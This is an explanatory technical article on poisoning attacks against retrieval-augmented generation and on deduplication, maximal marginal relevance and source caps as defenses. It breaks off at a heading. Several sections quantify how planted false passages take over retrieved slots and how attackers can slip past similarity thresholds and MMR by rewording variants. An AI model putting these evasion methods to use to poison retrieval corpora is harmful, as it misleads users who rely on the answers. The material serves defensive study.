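# Diversity, Deduplication and Source Limits on Retrieved Passages as a Defense Against Poisoning

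## How poisoned passages fill a retrieved result

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds a few short texts on the subject of a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers adopted RAG because a model's training data stop at some date, models make up facts, and general models have gaps in specialised fields. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity as examples of services that use it.

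The collection of texts is the weak point because much of it comes from places where outsiders can write, such as Wikipedia, news sites and the open web, and an insider can add text to a company's private files. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone adds false text to the collection to try to change the answer to a chosen question. The language model receives only a handful of texts for each question, so an attacker who plants several on the same question may supply most of what the model receives. Search engineers have three simple rules to limit this: drop texts that nearly repeat one another, prefer texts unlike those already chosen, and cap the number that any one source may supply.

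### From a question to five passages

Before any question arrives, engineers cut the documents in the collection, or corpus, into passages, short pieces that the system stores and retrieves as units. Zou and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. An encoder (a neural network trained for the purpose) turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of related meaning near one another. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns it into an embedding too.

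The retriever then scores every passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's. One common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two embeddings and equals 1 when they are the same. Another is the dot product, which also grows with the embeddings' magnitudes. The k passages with the highest scores form the top k, and each of the k places is called a slot. Research papers often set k at five. The reader, the language model that writes the answer, then receives the question, the five passages and an instruction to answer from them.

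In many systems, a fast method first draws up a long ranked list, called the candidate pool, and a slower method picks the final passages from it. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) used a pool of 50 passages chosen by BM25, a formula that scores the words a passage shares with the question. Contriever, an embedding-based retriever, then re-ranked the 50 and kept the top five. If a rule removes a passage from the top k, the system has to replace it with one from further down the same list, a step called the refill.

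### One question, from planting to answer

Zou and colleagues use the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" A Wikipedia passage in the corpus names Sam Altman. The attacker wants the answer "Tim Cook" and plants passages stating that Cook has held the post since 2024. When a user next asks the question, the encoder embeds it, the retriever finds the planted passages among the closest, and the reader writes "Tim Cook". The attacker does not modify the retriever or the reader and, in their threat model, cannot see the rest of the corpus or send test questions to the reader.

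A poisoned passage must meet two conditions to succeed. The retrieval condition is that it scores high enough on the target question to enter the top k. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when the passage is in its input. A passage can meet either condition without the other. On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches, planted text that matched the question but carried no false claim filled every slot but produced the attacker's answer in only 3% of cases. Text that carried the false claim but was not tuned to match the question took 48% of the slots and succeeded in 69% of cases. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text, the same untuned text took 99% of the slots and succeeded every time. An attacker can therefore succeed with a false article on the right subject, without any technical work on the retriever.

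In their main tests, Zou and colleagues planted five poisoned passages per question, the same number the retriever returned. They attacked 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, one of which, MS-MARCO, contains Bing searches. The results below are for an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever, with Google's PaLM 2 answering the questions.

| Question set | Legitimate passages in corpus | Slots held by poisoned passages | Attack success | Correct answers without attack |
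|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% | 70% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% | 80% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% | 83% |

With seven other reader models, the attack succeeded between 88% and 98% of the time. Access to the retriever's parameters helped the attacker fill more of the retrieved slots on NQ and MS-MARCO, but it did not raise the success rates with PaLM 2, which were 97%, 94% and 90%. Of 1,000 untargeted NQ questions, 0.3% retrieved a poisoned passage and none got a changed answer, so an operator who watches only average accuracy would probably notice nothing.

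The technical report *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes cases where the attack failed. In one, the attacker wanted GPT-4 to credit the lyrics of the carol "What Child Is This?" to John Newton, but one legitimate passage naming William Chatterton Dix was still among those retrieved, and GPT-4 answered with Dix. In other cases, the poisoned text itself mentioned the true answer, and the model used it.

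Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found the attack weaker in a later replication, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran the original code with GPT-4o-mini as both the reader and the writer of the poisoned passages, and success fell to 62% on NQ and 81% on each of the other two sets. The poisoned passages still reached the top five on NQ about as reliably as before, so retrieval did not cause the drop. When GPT-4.1 wrote the poisoned text instead, success on NQ against the same reader rose to 84%, so much of the shortfall came from less convincing false passages. Among the ten readers they compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attack markedly better than the rest. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest readers of late 2026, but the choice of reader does not affect how poisoned passages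 fill the retrieved slots.

### Why a few passages in millions can take most of the slots

Five poisoned passages among NQ's 2.68 million are about one in every 536,000. In the Wikipedia test, which had 21 million passages, they were one in every 4.2 million, but they still filled 95% of the retrieved slots for the NQ questions and changed 95% of the answers.

The size of the corpus hardly matters, because passages about other subjects, even millions of them, score too low on a given question to be retrieved. If the legitimate and poisoned passages are ranked separately by score, and there are no ties, poisoned passages hold at least m of the k slots exactly when the m-th best poisoned passage outscores the (k − m + 1)-th best legitimate one. Poisoned passages therefore take a majority of five slots (m = 3) only if the third-best poisoned passage outscores the third-best legitimate one. They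 take all five only if the fifth-best poisoned passage outscores the best legitimate one.

The third-best legitimate passage is often only loosely related to the question, so a poisoned passage written for that question easily outranks it. Zhang and colleagues examined the top five passages retrieved for each target question before any attack. For most NQ questions, only one of the five supported the correct answer, and the rest were loosely related text. They then added five correct, machine-written passages close to each question. This enlarged the NQ corpus by 500 passages, or 0.02%, and the attack's success rate dropped from 62% to 11%. With 30 correct passages per question, it dropped to 3%. Few real corpora hold 30 close statements of every fact an attacker might pick, so the experiment is more useful as evidence of how the attack works than as a remedy.

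Li and colleagues similarly observe that poison can be sparse in the corpus but dense in the retrieved set. For each question, they planted three passages that supported the same false answer in different words. At least one reached the top five for 94.1% of the targeted NQ questions, and all three did for 52.9%, giving the attacker a majority. These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because they added the passages directly to the pool of 50, skipping the BM25 stage. When they placed the passages in the corpus and made them pass through BM25 too, the shares fell to 76.6% and 19.9%, so this ordinary first stage prevented most of the majorities without any diversity rule.

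Published attacks choose how many passages to inject based on how many the retriever returns. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) uses six poisoned passages per question so that they make up most of a top-ten result. The coordinated attack in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) fills all ten slots, which defeats any defense that assumes poisoned passages will be a minority.

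### How to score the same attack

Suppose the attacker has planted three variants for the OpenAI question, and the retriever returns five passages, of which the first, second and fourth are poisoned. Exposure means that at least one of the top k passages is poisoned, so this question is exposed. Occupancy is the number of poisoned passages among those k, here three. Li and colleagues write it as m and say there is a retrieved adversarial majority when m exceeds k/2 rounded down, which for five passages means three or more.

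The other measures are rates, so they need a set of questions. Suppose the attacker targets ten questions in the same way, including the OpenAI question. No poisoned passage reaches the top five for two questions, one does for three questions, and all three poisoned passages do for the other five. The reader gives the attacker's answer to four questions, all of them exposed, the correct answer to three, and another wrong answer to three. Before the attack, it answered seven of the ten correctly.

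| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 8 of 10 questions | 80% |
| Occupancy, as a share of all slots | 18 of 50 slots | 36% |
| Attack success, all attacked questions | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Attack success, exposed questions only | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Clean accuracy | 7 of 10, nothing poisoned | 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | 3 of 10 | 30% |

These figures can change independently. A rule that left one poisoned passage in the results for each of the eight exposed questions would cut occupancy from 18 slots to 8 and leave exposure at 80%. The effect on attack success would depend on how the reader responds to a single false passage.

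Attack success rates need the most care because studies use different denominators. Zou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues count every target question. Li and colleagues lead with the rate among exposed questions, which is 57.6% for their undefended system, compared with 54.7% over all targeted questions. These rates are close because nearly all the questions were exposed. In their test with the BM25 stage, the rate among exposed questions was still 51.3%, but only 76.6% of questions were exposed, so the attack succeeded on about 39% of all questions. A defense that works by keeping poison out of the top k may therefore show no improvement in the exposed-only rate, because that rate excludes the questions it protects.

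Even without poisoning, a reader model can give the attacker's answer by its own error. In a controlled run by Li and colleagues with no poisoned passage in the context, this happened on 6.4% of questions. Zhang and colleagues avoid counting such errors by discarding in advance any question that the unattacked system already answers as the attacker would like.

Studies also differ on what counts as giving an answer. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appears in the reader's output. One GPT-4 reply credited *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams "in an alternate universe" but named Andrew Lloyd Webber as the real composer, and this counted as a success. On NQ, text matching and human judgement gave similar success rates, at 97% and 92% for GPT-4 and 97% and 98% for PaLM 2. Li and colleagues use the same text matching for both the true and false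 answers, so a reply that contains both counts as correct and as a successful attack, and the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

A defense can lower clean accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly when nothing is poisoned. Even without a defense, clean accuracy varies widely between studies that use questions from the same source. On NQ it was 70% for Zou and colleagues, 82% for Zhang and colleagues, and 32.8% for Li and colleagues, who used a reader with 7 billion parameters and a sample of 1,000 questions per run. A loss of five points means something different in each study, so it is safer to compare a defense with the undefended system in the same study than with a defense in another.

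### What the three rules limit

Near-duplicate collapsing keeps one passage from each group whose similarity exceeds a threshold, which limits the slots that almost identical passages can hold. (The filter that Zou and colleagues tried removed only exact copies, and it left the attack's success rates unchanged.) Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) fills the slots one at a time and lowers a candidate's score if it resembles passages already chosen. A repetitive passage therefore needs a higher relevance score to get in, but MMR sets no fixed limit on how many can. A per-source cap sets a maximum for each site, author or document, regardless of content. None of the three checks whether a claim is true, so a single false passage can pass them all if it is worded differently from the other passages and published under a separate name. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*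 (2025) describes an attack that plants only one passage per question. The rules can also exclude an accurate passage because it resembles another accurate one or comes from the same good source.

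## How near-duplicate collapsing works

A system that collapses near-duplicates has to decide which passages count as nearly the same, and then which one to keep. Search engineers developed most of the methods for the first decision in the 1990s and 2000s, to keep repeated pages out of web indexes. They were thinking of mirror sites, reprinted manuals and pages that differed only in a date or an advertisement, and mostly did not plan for authors trying to avoid a match.

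### Exact hashing

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, so a system can find exact copies among millions of passages by sorting the codes and looking for repeats. This method misses a copy with even one added comma, because standard functions such as SHA-1 and MD5 give completely different codes to two texts that differ in a single byte (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007, *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*).

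Cleaning the text first helps a little. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997) removed web formatting and capitalization so that pages with the same words in the same order matched whatever their layout. Such matching removes a lot of harmless repetition, and Henzinger (2006) reports in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* that it eliminated 25–30% of the pages in a Google crawl before her own comparison began. It did not remove the poisoned passages in *PoisonedRAG* because GPT-4 wrote each one separately and their wording differed.

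### Shared word sequences

A system can catch copies with small changes by comparing the short word sequences that two texts contain. In *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, Broder called these sequences shingles and measured resemblance as the number that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either, a ratio now usually called Jaccard similarity.

A 40-word passage has 38 three-word sequences (words 1–3, 2–4, and so on up to 38–40). A word in the middle belongs to three of them. If someone changes that word, 35 of the original sequences remain and three new ones appear, so the two versions share 35 of the 41 sequences that appear in either one, a similarity of 0.85. The table gives the same calculation for other edits, assuming that no sequence occurs twice.

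| Edit to a 40-word passage | Sequences in both | Sequences in either | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last word changed | 37 | 39 | 0.95 |
| First and second halves swapped | 36 | 40 | 0.90 |
| One middle word changed | 35 | 41 | 0.85 |
| Two neighbouring middle words changed | 34 | 42 | 0.81 |
| Two middle words changed, far apart | 32 | 44 | 0.73 |
| 40 new words added at the end | 38 | 78 | 0.49 |

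A threshold of 0.80 catches the first four edits and misses the last two. It also misses any thorough rewording, which may leave no three-word sequence intact. A longer passage can have more changes and still be caught. In a 100-word passage, three scattered changes leave the similarity at 0.83, and a fourth lowers it to 0.78.

The length of the sequences matters just as much. Broder warned that long sequences may be too sensitive, because one changed word alters every sequence that contains it. The single middle edit above gives a similarity of 0.76 with five-word sequences, but 0.51 with the ten-word sequences that Broder and colleagues used on whole web pages. Settings that suit pages can therefore fail to match two passages that differ by one word.

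Broder also defined containment, which divides the number of shared sequences by the number in one of the texts instead of the number that appear in either. The padded copy in the last row of the table contains the whole original, so dividing by the number of sequences in the original gives a score of 1. The drawback is that a long article that accurately quotes a short passage also scores 1.

### MinHash and banding

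The 2.68 million passages for Natural Questions make about 3.6 trillion pairs, more than any operator would want to compare. MinHash reduces the work by replacing each passage's list of sequences with a small set of numbers. The system applies a hash function to every sequence in the passage and stores only the smallest result, then repeats this with, say, 100 different functions. For any one function, the probability that two passages have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity, because the smallest value across both passages is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and the two minima match only when it comes from a shared one.

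The share of the 100 minima that agree is an estimate of the similarity. Its standard error is √(J(1−J)/100), where J is the true similarity. For a pair with a true similarity of 0.85, the standard error is about 0.035, so the estimate will sometimes fall below 0.80.

Banding finds likely pairs without comparing every passage with every other. Suppose the system splits the 100 minima into 20 bands of five and treats two passages as a candidate pair if they agree on all five numbers in at least one band. A pair with similarity s agrees on a given band with probability s⁵ and fails to agree on any of the 20 with probability (1−s⁵)²⁰, so the system finds the pair with probability 1−(1−s⁵)²⁰. For the one-word edit, s is 35/41 and s⁵ is about 0.45, so banding misses roughly six such pairs in a million. For a pair at 0.32, s⁵ is 0.0034 and banding finds the pair about 6.5% of the time.

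Passages from two copies of the same article can have low similarity if the system starts cutting each copy at a different point. For example, two 100-word passages may overlap by only 50 words. They then share 48 of their 148 distinct three-word sequences, a similarity of 0.32.

Operators choose the number and size of the bands to suit their threshold. The settings below come from projects that prepared text for training language models: *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) and *Zyda* (2024). All three used a threshold of 0.80, and *Zyda* also tried 0.40. The percentages follow from the banding formula.

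| Bands × hashes | Found at 0.32 | Found at 0.50 | Found at 0.80 | Found at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 5 (example above) | 6.5% | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 16 × 4 (*SomaliWeb v1*) | 16% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 14 × 8 (*Mix, MinHash, and Match*) | 0.2% | 5% | 92% | 99% |
| 9 × 13 (*Zyda*, for 0.80) | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 40% | 69% |

Fewer, larger bands produce fewer false candidates but miss more real copies near the threshold. *SomaliWeb v1* could tolerate many false candidates because it then calculated the exact Jaccard similarity of each pair. In the example, banding selects the passage with two scattered changes as a candidate about 99% of the time, but an exact check at 0.80 rejects it as a duplicate, so the threshold determines the outcome and MinHash only saves time.

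In a manual check for *Zyda*, most pairs found at a similarity threshold of 0.80 looked very similar, while those found at 0.40 began to include copies of a text in different formats. The mathematics holds only if nobody writes text with the hash functions in mind. Broder and colleagues described the security of their system as rather limited because it sampled every document by one fixed method. They wrote that choosing a new sample from a larger stored set would be safer but would need much more storage.

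### SimHash

SimHash reduces a text to one short fingerprint, often 64 bits long, and similar texts get similar fingerprints. As Manku and colleagues describe it, the system keeps 64 running totals, starting at zero, and hashes each word or phrase in the text to 64 bits. For each bit, it adds the word or phrase's weight to the matching total if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0. Each positive total becomes a 1 in the fingerprint and the others become 0. Changing one word in a long page shifts the totals only slightly, so few of them change sign and few bits of the fingerprint change.

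Manku and colleagues tested this on eight billion web pages and treated two pages as near-duplicates if at most three of the 64 bits differed. In their sample, about a quarter of the matches were wrong, and the method missed about a quarter of the real near-duplicates. The same limit would be too strict for short passages. If all words are distinct and carry equal weight, changing one word in a 1,000-word text flips about one bit on average, but changing one word in a 40-word passage flips between four and five.

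When the features are single words, SimHash ignores word order. It catches a copy with its sentences rearranged, but it can also match texts that use the same words to make different claims. Henzinger tested SimHash and a version of shingling on 1.6 billion pages and had a person judge samples of the matches. In those samples, 50% of the SimHash matches and 38% of the shingling matches were correct. Both methods were more accurate on pairs from different websites (90% for SimHash and 86% for shingling) than on pairs from the same site, where pages share menus and standard text.

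SimHash matched many pages from a British business directory that shared about 1,000 words and differed in one to five, mainly the phone number. Every such match in the judged sample was wrong. Shingling matched none of these pages in that sample, because scattered changes break many word sequences. But it wrongly matched pages from a genetics database that were 200 to 400 words long and differed in one unbroken run of 10 to 30 words. When Henzinger required a pair to pass both tests, with a looser limit for SimHash, 79% of the matches were correct, but the combined test missed about a fifth of the correct pairs that shingling had found.

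### Embedding similarity

A retrieval system already has an embedding for each passage, so it can also treat two passages as near-duplicates when their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. This can catch a copy that replaces many words with synonyms, even if it shares no three-word sequence with the original. How much rewording it catches depends on the encoder and the threshold.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.98, which does not remove most reworded passages, and then uses a separate step to look for looser groups. In 896 of 900 attacked questions, the embeddings of the poisoned passages were closer to one another than to those of the legitimate passages. How close varied a good deal between question sets, so the looser step calculates a new distance limit for each question. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varies the style of the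 poisoned passages, which spreads them further apart and weakens filters of this kind.

A lower cosine similarity threshold would catch more variants but also merge more of the accurate passages about the same fact. An embedding largely reflects what a passage is about, so a copy that gives a different year or dose is likely to stay very close to the original. Cosine similarity is therefore no better than SimHash at separating a harmless copy from a contradiction.

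### Chains of similar passages

A passage may match several others that do not match one another, so finding pairs is not enough. Suppose passage B is passage A with one middle word changed, and passage C is B with another word changed, far from that one. A and B have a similarity of 0.85, as do B and C, but A and C have only 0.73. At a threshold of 0.80, B matches both A and C, but A does not match C.

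Broder and colleagues link every matching pair and treat all documents connected by links, directly or indirectly, as one group. *SomaliWeb v1* and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* do the same. A, B and C then form one group, and the system keeps one of them. In a longer chain of 12 such edits, spaced so that no sequence contains two changed words, the last version shares just 2 of 74 sequences with the first, a similarity of 0.03, but every link still passes at 0.85. Broder gives the everyday example of a paper whose consecutive versions are roughly the same, although version 100 is probably far from version 1.

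Collapsing near-duplicates can remove a passage with unique content if a series of intermediate versions connects it to a quite different passage. Revisions to policies and product pages naturally produce such series, and an attacker could plant one.

Engineers can prevent long chains by comparing each passage with one representative of the group instead of with every member. Broder suggested this and gave the first member as the simplest choice of representative. The result then depends on the processing order. If the system takes A first, it drops B and keeps C, but if it takes B first, it drops both A and C. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) sets a second threshold that all pairs within a group must meet. This also limits chaining, but two matching notes may end up in different groups, again depending on the order.

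### When to collapse, and the refill

An operator can collapse near-duplicates when building the index or when answering a question. *Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near Duplicate Detection* (2021) notes that doing it early can shrink the index, while doing it late spares users repeated results. Early collapsing also does not delay answers. *SomaliWeb v1* removed 113,896 documents in one pass, keeping one from each of 82,679 groups.

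However, projects like these compare whole documents, so they may miss a paragraph copied into a longer article, even though the retriever will later treat that paragraph as a separate passage. Deleting duplicates early also affects every future question, including questions about the detail on which two copies differ. Broder and colleagues add that groups computed in advance use a single fixed threshold and reflect the pages as they were on the day of the crawl. Their on-demand comparison needed more storage and usually took a few seconds, but it worked for new and changed pages.

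Comparing passages at query time takes little compute because a retrieval system only has to compare those in the candidate pool. A pool of 50 has 1,225 pairs, few enough to compare directly without banding. The important choice is whether to collapse duplicates before or after cutting the pool to k passages.

Suppose k is five and the pool holds eight passages. P1 to P4 are poisoned near-duplicates of one another, and L1 to L4 are legitimate and distinct. The retriever ranks them P1, P2, L1, P3, L2, P4, L3, L4.

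| Procedure | Passages the reader receives | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsing | P1, P2, L1, P3, L2 | 3 of 5 |
| Cut to five, then collapse | P1, L1, L2 | 1 of 3 |
| The same, then add the next two unchecked | P1, L1, L2, P4, L3 | 2 of 5 |
| Collapse the pool, then cut to five | P1, L1, L2, L3, L4 | 1 of 5 |

Collapsing after the cut removes P2 and P3 without replacing them, so the reader gets three passages instead of five. Even without an attacker, the reader gets only one passage if the top five are all reprints of one news agency story. A refill fixes this only if the system checks each new passage against those it has kept, because otherwise P4 gets in. The simplest procedure is to go down the ranked pool, accept each passage that is not a near-duplicate of one already accepted, and stop at five. This gives the same result as the last row and avoids chains, since it compares passages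 only with accepted ones.

The candidate pool has to be large enough to still fill the reader's slots after near-duplicates are collapsed. If eight of ten candidates are copies of one another, only three distinct passages remain, which is too few to fill five slots. Jiao and colleagues fetch ten candidates when k is five, then remove near-duplicates and suspicious groups. They give the reader whatever is left, so the number of passages varies from question to question.

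### Which copy survives

Suppose a legitimate 40-word passage gives the year a bridge opened, and an attacker publishes a copy with a different year. At a similarity of 0.85, the rule treats the two as near-duplicates and keeps one. If it keeps the false copy, it removes the only true passage and makes the attack stronger. Without the rule, the reader might have received both passages and still given the true answer, as GPT-4 did with the Christmas carol.

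Jiao and colleagues keep the higher-ranked copy, which is the natural choice at query time. Two passages that differ in one figure will have almost the same score, so a slight advantage decides which one stays, and attackers write their passages to score well on the target question. But if the system compares three-word sequences with a threshold of 0.80, attackers can change very little before the two passages no longer count as near-duplicates. Adding three words to the end of the altered copy lowers the similarity from 0.85 to just under 0.80, and the system then keeps both passages.

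Keeping the older copy is safer against this attack. The web crawler that Manku and colleagues describe ignores a new page that nearly matches one it already has, so a later forgery cannot displace the original. The date must come from the system's own records, since an attacker can put any date on a page. An attacker can still get a false page kept by publishing first on a new subject. The rule also blocks honest corrections. When a company changes its chief executive, the updated page may differ from the old one by a single name, and the system will keep the outdated version. Keeping the newest copy solves that problem but lets an attacker replace the original by publishing later. *SomaliWeb v1* keeps the longest document, which is reasonable for training data, but in a retrieval system an attacker could replace the original by adding one word.

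An operator with a list of trusted sources can keep the copy from the most trusted one. This is probably the best of these rules for the bridge example, because the attacker would have to get the false year into a listed source, which is harder but not impossible. *PoisonedRAG* cites a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. If neither copy comes from a listed source, the system must choose by score, age or length. Researchers do not appear to have tested the age or trusted-source rules against attackers, so the case for either rests on reasoning about how it works.

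The system could also keep two passages separate when the words that differ are numbers, dates or names. This would have prevented the false matches in the phone directory and would let the reader see both years for the bridge. However, each extra passage kept takes up a slot, and an attacker could exploit the rule by changing an irrelevant number in every copy so that none of them collapse.

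## How maximal marginal relevance chooses passages

Near-duplicate collapsing applies only to passages above a similarity threshold, so an attacker can escape it entirely by changing a copy just enough to fall below that threshold. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) instead applies a penalty that grows with a candidate's similarity to the passages already picked, so a reworded copy still loses part of its score.

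Carbonell and Goldstein proposed the rule in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (1998) to reduce repetition in search results and automatic summaries. Their longer paper, *Summarization*, gives the example of a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters and finds more than 30 stories in a row about the same crash. Neither paper considers attackers, but an attacker who plants several passages on one question deliberately produces a similar list.

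### The rule

For each slot, the system gives every remaining candidate this score and picks the highest:

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any passage already picked)

Relevance is the candidate's similarity to the question, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. The system picks the most relevant candidate first, because there is no penalty before the first pick. After each pick, it compares the new passage with the remaining candidates, raises their penalties where necessary, and repeats until it has k passages.

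The penalty depends only on the closest passage already picked. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to one picked passage and 0.2 to three others gets the same penalty as one with a similarity of 0.9 to all four.

At λ = 1 there is no penalty, so the passages keep their ordinary ranking. At λ = 0 relevance has no weight, and the system selects only for difference from the passages it has already picked. Carbonell and Goldstein advised users to start at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then rewrite the query and search again at about 0.7. This suits a person who can search twice, but a basic RAG system gives the language model only one set of passages, so the operator has to choose λ in advance.

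Operators choose different values. *Paper Circle* (2026) describes a research-paper search tool that uses 0.8, 0.65 or 0.5, depending on whether the user prefers relevance or variety. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) tried 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 on a sample of training questions from each dataset and kept the best. Developers can turn on MMR with a single setting in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used RAG toolkits. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Right Balance* that both toolkits leave it off by default and give no guidance on when to use it.

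### A worked example

Suppose the pool holds three poisoned passages, P1 to P3, and three legitimate ones, L1 to L3. The reader takes three passages, and λ is 0.7. Each poisoned passage has a similarity of 0.55 to each legitimate one. L1 and L2 have a similarity of 0.60 to each other, and L3 has a similarity of 0.50 to both. These numbers are invented, and the two cases below differ only in how similar the poisoned passages are to one another.

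P1 has the highest relevance, 0.90, so it takes the first slot in both cases. The table gives the scores for the other two slots, with the winner of each in bold.

| Candidate | Relevance | Second slot, variants at 0.95 | Third slot, variants at 0.95 | Second slot, variants at 0.65 | Third slot, variants at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 0.89 | 0.338 | 0.338 | **0.428** | – |
| P3 | 0.88 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.421 | **0.421** |
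| L1 | 0.80 | **0.395** | – | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| L2 | 0.78 | 0.381 | **0.366** | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| L3 | 0.70 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

When the poisoned passages are nearly identical, P2 scores 0.7 × 0.89 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.338 for the second slot. L1 scores 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.395 and takes the slot. L2's score then drops slightly because it resembles L1, but it stays above P2's. The reader receives P1, L1 and L2, so the attacker holds one slot instead of the three it would have held without MMR.

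When the similarity between poisoned passages falls to 0.65, P2's penalty drops from 0.285 to 0.195, so P2 takes the second slot. P3 takes the third in the same way. The attacker again holds all three slots, as they would without MMR.

### The break-even similarity

To find the point where the result changes, take a variant with relevance r_p and similarity s to the poisoned passage in the first slot. Its legitimate competitor has relevance r_c and similarity s_c to that same passage. The variant wins the second slot if

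λr_p − (1 − λ)s > λr_c − (1 − λ)s_c

Moving s to one side and dividing by 1 − λ gives

s < s_c + (λ / (1 − λ)) × (r_p − r_c)

In the example, λ / (1 − λ) is 7/3 and P2's relevance is 0.09 higher than L1's, so the break-even similarity is 0.55 + 0.21 = 0.76. A variant beats L1 only if its similarity is below 0.76. If several legitimate passages compete, the variant has to beat the one with the highest MMR score, which is not always the most relevant.

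The same calculation for the third slot shows that the attacker holds all three slots when the variants' similarity to one another is below about 0.74, two when it is between 0.74 and 0.86, and one when it is above 0.86.

A variant can therefore be selected even if it is more similar to the other poisoned passages than to any legitimate one. Jiao and colleagues found this pattern, and it also holds in the example at 0.65. Under MMR, a variant only has to be different enough for its advantage in relevance to outweigh the extra similarity penalty. Whether real attackers can reword that much without losing relevance is a separate question.

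The factor λ / (1 − λ) grows quickly as λ approaches 1, so moderate changes in λ have large effects. The next table repeats the example at five values of λ.

| λ | Break-even for the second slot | Attacker's slots, variants at 0.65 | Attacker's slots, variants at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
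| 0.9 | 1.36 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so at a break-even similarity of 1.36, even an exact copy of P1 with P2's relevance would beat L1. In this example, that happens at any λ above about 0.83.

A low λ lets in passages that have little to do with the question, although these results seem to favor it. At λ = 0.3, the third slot goes to L3 instead of the more relevant L2, because L2 resembles L1. If the variants have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, even a passage with zero relevance and a similarity of 0.55 to P1 would score higher than P2.

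Brouillette and colleagues give the example of a real question that needed two articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". The ordinary ranking returned five almost identical articles on the honours lists of different years. With λ at 0.5, MMR kept the 1925 list and replaced the other four with articles such as "Edward VII" and "Julius Meinl V", but still missed "George V". Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) report in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* that turning MMR off was one of the three largest single improvements to retrieval in their tests without poisoning.

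### Score scales and the candidate pool

MMR subtracts a similarity from a relevance score, which makes sense only if the two are on comparable scales. This is easy to arrange when both are cosine similarities from the same encoder. But Carbonell and Goldstein allowed the two measures to differ, and many systems use different ones.

BM25 scores, for example, have no upper limit. If λ is 0.7, a one-point difference in BM25 between two candidates contributes 0.7 to the difference in their MMR scores, while their similarity penalties can differ by at most 0.3 when similarities run from 0 to 1. The more relevant candidate therefore wins however repetitive it is, which in effect turns MMR off without the operator noticing.

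Engineers usually deal with this by rescaling the relevance scores, but the choice of method matters. One common method maps the lowest score in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1. In the example, where relevances range from 0.70 to 0.90, P2 becomes 0.95 and L1 becomes 0.50. The gap between them grows from 0.09 to 0.45, and the break-even rises to 1.60. The attacker then takes all three slots, even with variants at 0.95 and λ at 0.7.

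Adding one irrelevant passage with a relevance of 0.20 to the pool stretches the range, even though the system never picks that passage. The rescaled gap between P2 and L1 shrinks to about 0.13, the break-even falls to 0.85, and the attacker gets two slots instead of three. A value of λ therefore means little unless one also knows the scoring method and the pool. The encoder matters too, because some encoders give most pairs of passages high similarities and others spread the similarities over a wider range.

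Sung, Zhou and colleagues used a mixed arrangement of this kind in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026). They set λ to 0.7 and chose ten passages from a pool of 50, using normalized relevance scores. They measured similarity between passages with latent semantic analysis, an older technique that represents texts by patterns in the words they use.

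The size of the pool also limits what MMR can do. If the pool holds only k passages, MMR can change their order, but the reader receives the same ones. In the example, a pool of three would contain only P1, P2 and P3, so the reader would receive only the attacker's passages at any λ. Brouillette and colleagues usually selected five or ten passages from 100, and *Beyond Single Embeddings* used a pool of 500.

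A larger pool helps only if it contains legitimate passages relevant enough to be selected. With λ at 0.7 and a similarity of 0.95 between variants, a legitimate passage with a similarity of 0.55 to P1 needs a relevance of at least 0.72 to outscore P2. L3 falls just short, and hundreds of less relevant passages further down the list would also fail.

Choosing five passages from 50 takes little computation. The system compares each new pick only with the remaining candidates, so it makes at most 190 comparisons between passages. Sung and colleagues measured about 1.5 milliseconds of extra delay per query.

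### Determinantal point processes

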